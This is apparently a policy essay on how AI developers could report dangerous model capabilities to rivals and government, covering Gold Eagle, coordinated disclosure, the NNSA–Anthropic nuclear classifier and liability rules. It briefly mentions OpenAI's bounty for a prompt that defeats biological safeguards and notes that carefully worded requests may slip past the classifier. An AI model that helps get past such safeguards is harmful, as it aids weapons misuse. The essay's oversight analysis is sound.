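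The Frontier Model Forum's March 2025 agreement lets member companies tell one another about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. This is the most direct way for a developer to warn a rival, and the contract can limit what the rival does with the details. The contract can't exempt the companies from antitrust or export law, so a rival that receives an export-controlled transcript may need a license before its foreign engineers can read it. Developers outside the forum have no right to its warnings.

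Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, led to two more channels, both for cybersecurity. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs the Treasury to work with other agencies, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure to form a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. The White House (2026) launched it in July as Gold Eagle. According to Wiley Rein's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), AI tools now find more software flaws than people can easily handle, so the clearinghouse checks incoming reports and removes duplicates. It then sends them through an existing disclosure platform at Carnegie Mellon University to the vendors and operators who can repair the software.

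Gold Eagle relies on the 2015 act for its legal protections, and industry associations told House leaders in July that another lapse would put the whole program at risk. Companies are wary even with the act in force. American Banker's *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* reports that the Treasury had promised banks that the results of their security scans would stay private and away from regulators. That promise is hard to reconcile with a clearinghouse that four agencies run together. Avi Gesser, a lawyer who advises financial firms, thinks the biggest risk is that companies will share sensitive flaws without knowing who will see them.

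The order's other channel is a voluntary review of new models. A developer can ask the government whether a model's cyber abilities are strong enough to make it a "covered frontier model", which the director of the National Security Agency decides. If they are, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other trusted partners. The order calls for confidentiality and intellectual property protections but says it creates no rights anyone can enforce against the government, so a company whose secrets leaked would have to sue under a contract or some other law. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the White House has no plans to publish the framework, so outsiders can't judge its terms.

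The Congressional Research Service notes that a voluntary review leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part, and that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems creates a target for attackers. Developers may also doubt that the process will stay voluntary. The order states that its section on the review does not authorize mandatory licensing, but ten days later the Commerce Department used a different law to impose a license requirement on Anthropic.

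Neither channel is designed for weapons findings. A developer that uses its model to find a software flaw can report the flaw to Gold Eagle, but it has no comparable office to notify if it discovers that the model gives expert help with a toxin.

### Coordinated disclosure of dangerous capabilities

A 2024 proposal called Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities would have created that office. A dual-use capability here is an ability of an AI model that seriously threatens public safety but may also help defenders. The proposal draws on interviews with 66 experts in government, industry and research, and adapts a cybersecurity practice in which someone who finds a flaw tells the people who can fix it before telling the public.

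The people who report, called finders, include developers, the evaluators they hire, independent researchers and government testers. Finders send their evidence to a coordinator, preferably a federal office, which checks it, judges how serious it is and decides who should see it. The recipients, called defenders, are the government agencies, AI developers and companies, such as makers of synthetic DNA, that can reduce the danger.

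Suppose an outside tester finds that an unreleased model reliably helps novices with a laboratory step that used to require an expert. She tells the developer and the coordinator. The coordinator's staff confirm that the finding concerns biology and pass it to the Department of Health and Human Services, which brings together a working group. The developer strengthens its filter, and DNA companies review how they screen orders. The agencies learn months before the public that this kind of help is becoming available, which gives them time to prepare before weaker models, including open-weight ones, catch up.

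The researchers estimated that the office would need about 15 staff and $8 million a year to handle between 100 and 1,000 reports, most of them from five to ten companies. They wanted Congress to protect companies and whistleblowers and to require developers to report by set deadlines. They considered placing the office in BIS, the Energy Department or the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI), among other agencies. BIS had experience with such reports, but it also fines exporters, so a developer might hesitate to send it a transcript of uncertain legal status. CAISI seems the better choice for that reason, provided the Energy Department receives anything nuclear.

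Little of this exists for CBRN findings. The proposed coordinator would also have had to build on a 2023 executive order requiring developers to report some test results to the government, which Trump rescinded on his first day back in office. Gold Eagle is structured much like the proposal, but it deals with flaws in ordinary software, not dangerous abilities in AI models. Lehane has urged the government to make CAISI its "front door" for AI companies and the hub for testing and coordination between agencies. That would provide a coordinator but would not require developers to report to it.

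States and companies have created other channels. Besides setting public transparency rules, California's SB 53 protects some employees who report serious dangers. It also requires large developers to send the state's emergency services office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, and exempts those summaries from the state's public records law. The office is suited to disaster planning but is unlikely to have staff who can evaluate a virology transcript. In 2025, OpenAI offered $25,000 to vetted independent researchers who could find one prompt that defeated its biological safeguards on ten test questions. Participants had to sign a non-disclosure agreement, so only OpenAI received the findings.

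### A nuclear classifier that kept both sides' secrets

The National Nuclear Security Administration and Anthropic found a way to cooperate without either handing over its most sensitive material. The agency knows which questions about nuclear weapons are worrying, but much of that knowledge is classified. Anthropic didn't want to give the government its users' private conversations, where people might ask such questions.

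The agency had been testing Claude models for nuclear risks since 2024. Its experts wrote a list of indicators that separate worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy, including only as much detail as they could lawfully share with Anthropic's engineers. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier that sorts conversations into those two groups. To test it, the company generated several hundred artificial prompts, ran the classifier on them and reviewed the results with the agency, without any user's conversation leaving the company.

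Anthropic reported in August 2025 that the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the test prompts about nuclear weapons and raised no false alarms, for an overall accuracy of about 96 percent. These are good results for a small test on invented data, but the classifier could still make many errors in use. A few hundred prompts can't rule out a false alarm rate of one in 200, which would mean 5,000 false alarms in a million harmless conversations. On real traffic, the classifier did flag some harmless conversations when events in the Middle East led more people to ask about nuclear weapons, and Anthropic needed a further layer of review to identify these false alarms.

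It is harder to know what the classifier misses in use, because nobody has a full list of the dangerous conversations. A determined user's requests may also be more carefully worded than the artificial prompts were. The classifier recognizes worrying subjects but does not show Anthropic whether an answer is correct. This limits engineers who want to measure the danger, but it also allowed the agency to help without revealing secrets.

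The method solves only part of the reporting problem. The agency gave the company guidance, but the arrangement alone does not give the agency information about what real users are asking or extend the same protection to rival developers. Anthropic said it would share the approach through the Frontier Model Forum so that other developers could copy it. A similar list for biology would raise fewer classification problems because much less of the knowledge is secret. It would be harder to write, however, because legitimate researchers ask many of the same questions as attackers.

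### Liability shields and careless conduct

OpenAI wants Congress to go beyond protecting reports. Lehane proposed that companies that partner with CAISI receive liability protections such as preemption, under which federal law would displace state laws on the safety and security of advanced models. He argued that conflicting state rules slow companies down and that the federal government should lead on national security. These protections might also give CAISI access to models it doesn't currently see, since small developers would have a strong reason to partner with it.

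A company would earn the reward just by joining. Suppose CAISI tells a partner that its new model gives novices strong help with a toxin, and the company releases the model unchanged. Nothing in Lehane's description would end the partnership, so the company could still escape SB 53, including its penalties for misleading the public about the risk. A victim might still be able to sue for negligence, because ordinary negligence law does not focus on advanced AI. But "liability protections" is a broad phrase, and Congress could extend the protections to those lawsuits too.

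The 2015 act has less of this problem. It protects a company that tells others about a weakness, but the company is still responsible for what happens if it does nothing about the weakness. A careless company can still benefit in some cases, because a regulator that learns of a failure only through a protected report may be unable to act on it.

Legal protection for AI developers who report findings could carry conditions like those in aviation. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential safety reports from pilots and others, removing their names before anyone else uses the information. The Federal Aviation Administration, which can suspend a pilot's license, waives the penalty for a violation if it was inadvertent and the pilot reported it to NASA within ten days. Accidents and crimes do not qualify. Protection for AI developers could require a prompt and complete report, and exclude deliberate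 or reckless conduct. It could also require the company to follow CAISI's recommendations or explain in writing why it won't.

Even with these conditions, a shield against private lawsuits would leave some people injured by ordinary carelessness without compensation. Congress could pay them from a fund that developers finance, as it pays for vaccine injuries from a tax on vaccines. Without such a fund, the public would bear the losses so that companies would report openly, and a narrower law that protects only the report would be fairer. Congress may have to decide soon, because a bipartisan draft from June 2026 would temporarily preempt certain state AI laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

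### Voluntary protection or a duty to report

A voluntary channel is quicker to create than a mandatory one, and people who choose to report may explain more than the law would require. It works least well for the most important findings, because a developer with an alarming result has the most to lose by sharing it. A finding can be worth far more to society than to the developer that shares it, as in the illustrative calculation. A duty to report helps close that gap by penalizing developers that withhold findings, whereas legal protection only makes sharing less harmful to them.

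Congress has already paired a duty to report cyberattacks with confidentiality for the reports. A 2022 law requires operators of critical infrastructure to report serious incidents within 72 hours, once regulations bring the duty into effect. The statute, as CustomsMobile reproduces it, exempts the reports from the Freedom of Information Act and restricts their use in regulatory actions. It also keeps the reports out of evidence in court, but not the company's other records of the incident, so a victim who sues the company is no worse off than if it had never reported.

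A similar duty would benefit AI developers, because a company that reports voluntarily may look more dangerous than competitors that stay silent. If every developer had to report, a company's report would be much weaker evidence that it is more dangerous than the others.

Dangerous AI abilities differ from cyberattacks in that a developer usually discovers them only by running an evaluation, while an attack happens whether or not the victim is looking for one. A duty to report without a duty to test would therefore fall mainly on companies careful enough to test. The Congressional Research Service lists a pending bill that would require evaluations of certain models before release, and a reporting duty could accompany a requirement of that kind. The law would also need a clear threshold for reporting. If it were too low, companies would send the office too many minor results, and if companies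 could set it themselves, they might set it so high that they never had to report.

A workable compromise would require developers to report their conclusions and let them share most of the detail voluntarily through a protected channel. Within 72 hours of confirming that a model had exceeded a threshold set by CAISI, the company would tell CAISI which model it was, the general kind of help it gave and what safeguards were in place. CAISI's experts could then ask to read the model's answers on the company's own system. The government would hold few dangerous documents that anyone could steal or request, and the first report would rarely contain controlled information.

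The company would still worry that its report might delay a launch. The law could protect the company from punishment for reporting, but it should not guarantee that officials will allow the sale of a dangerous model.
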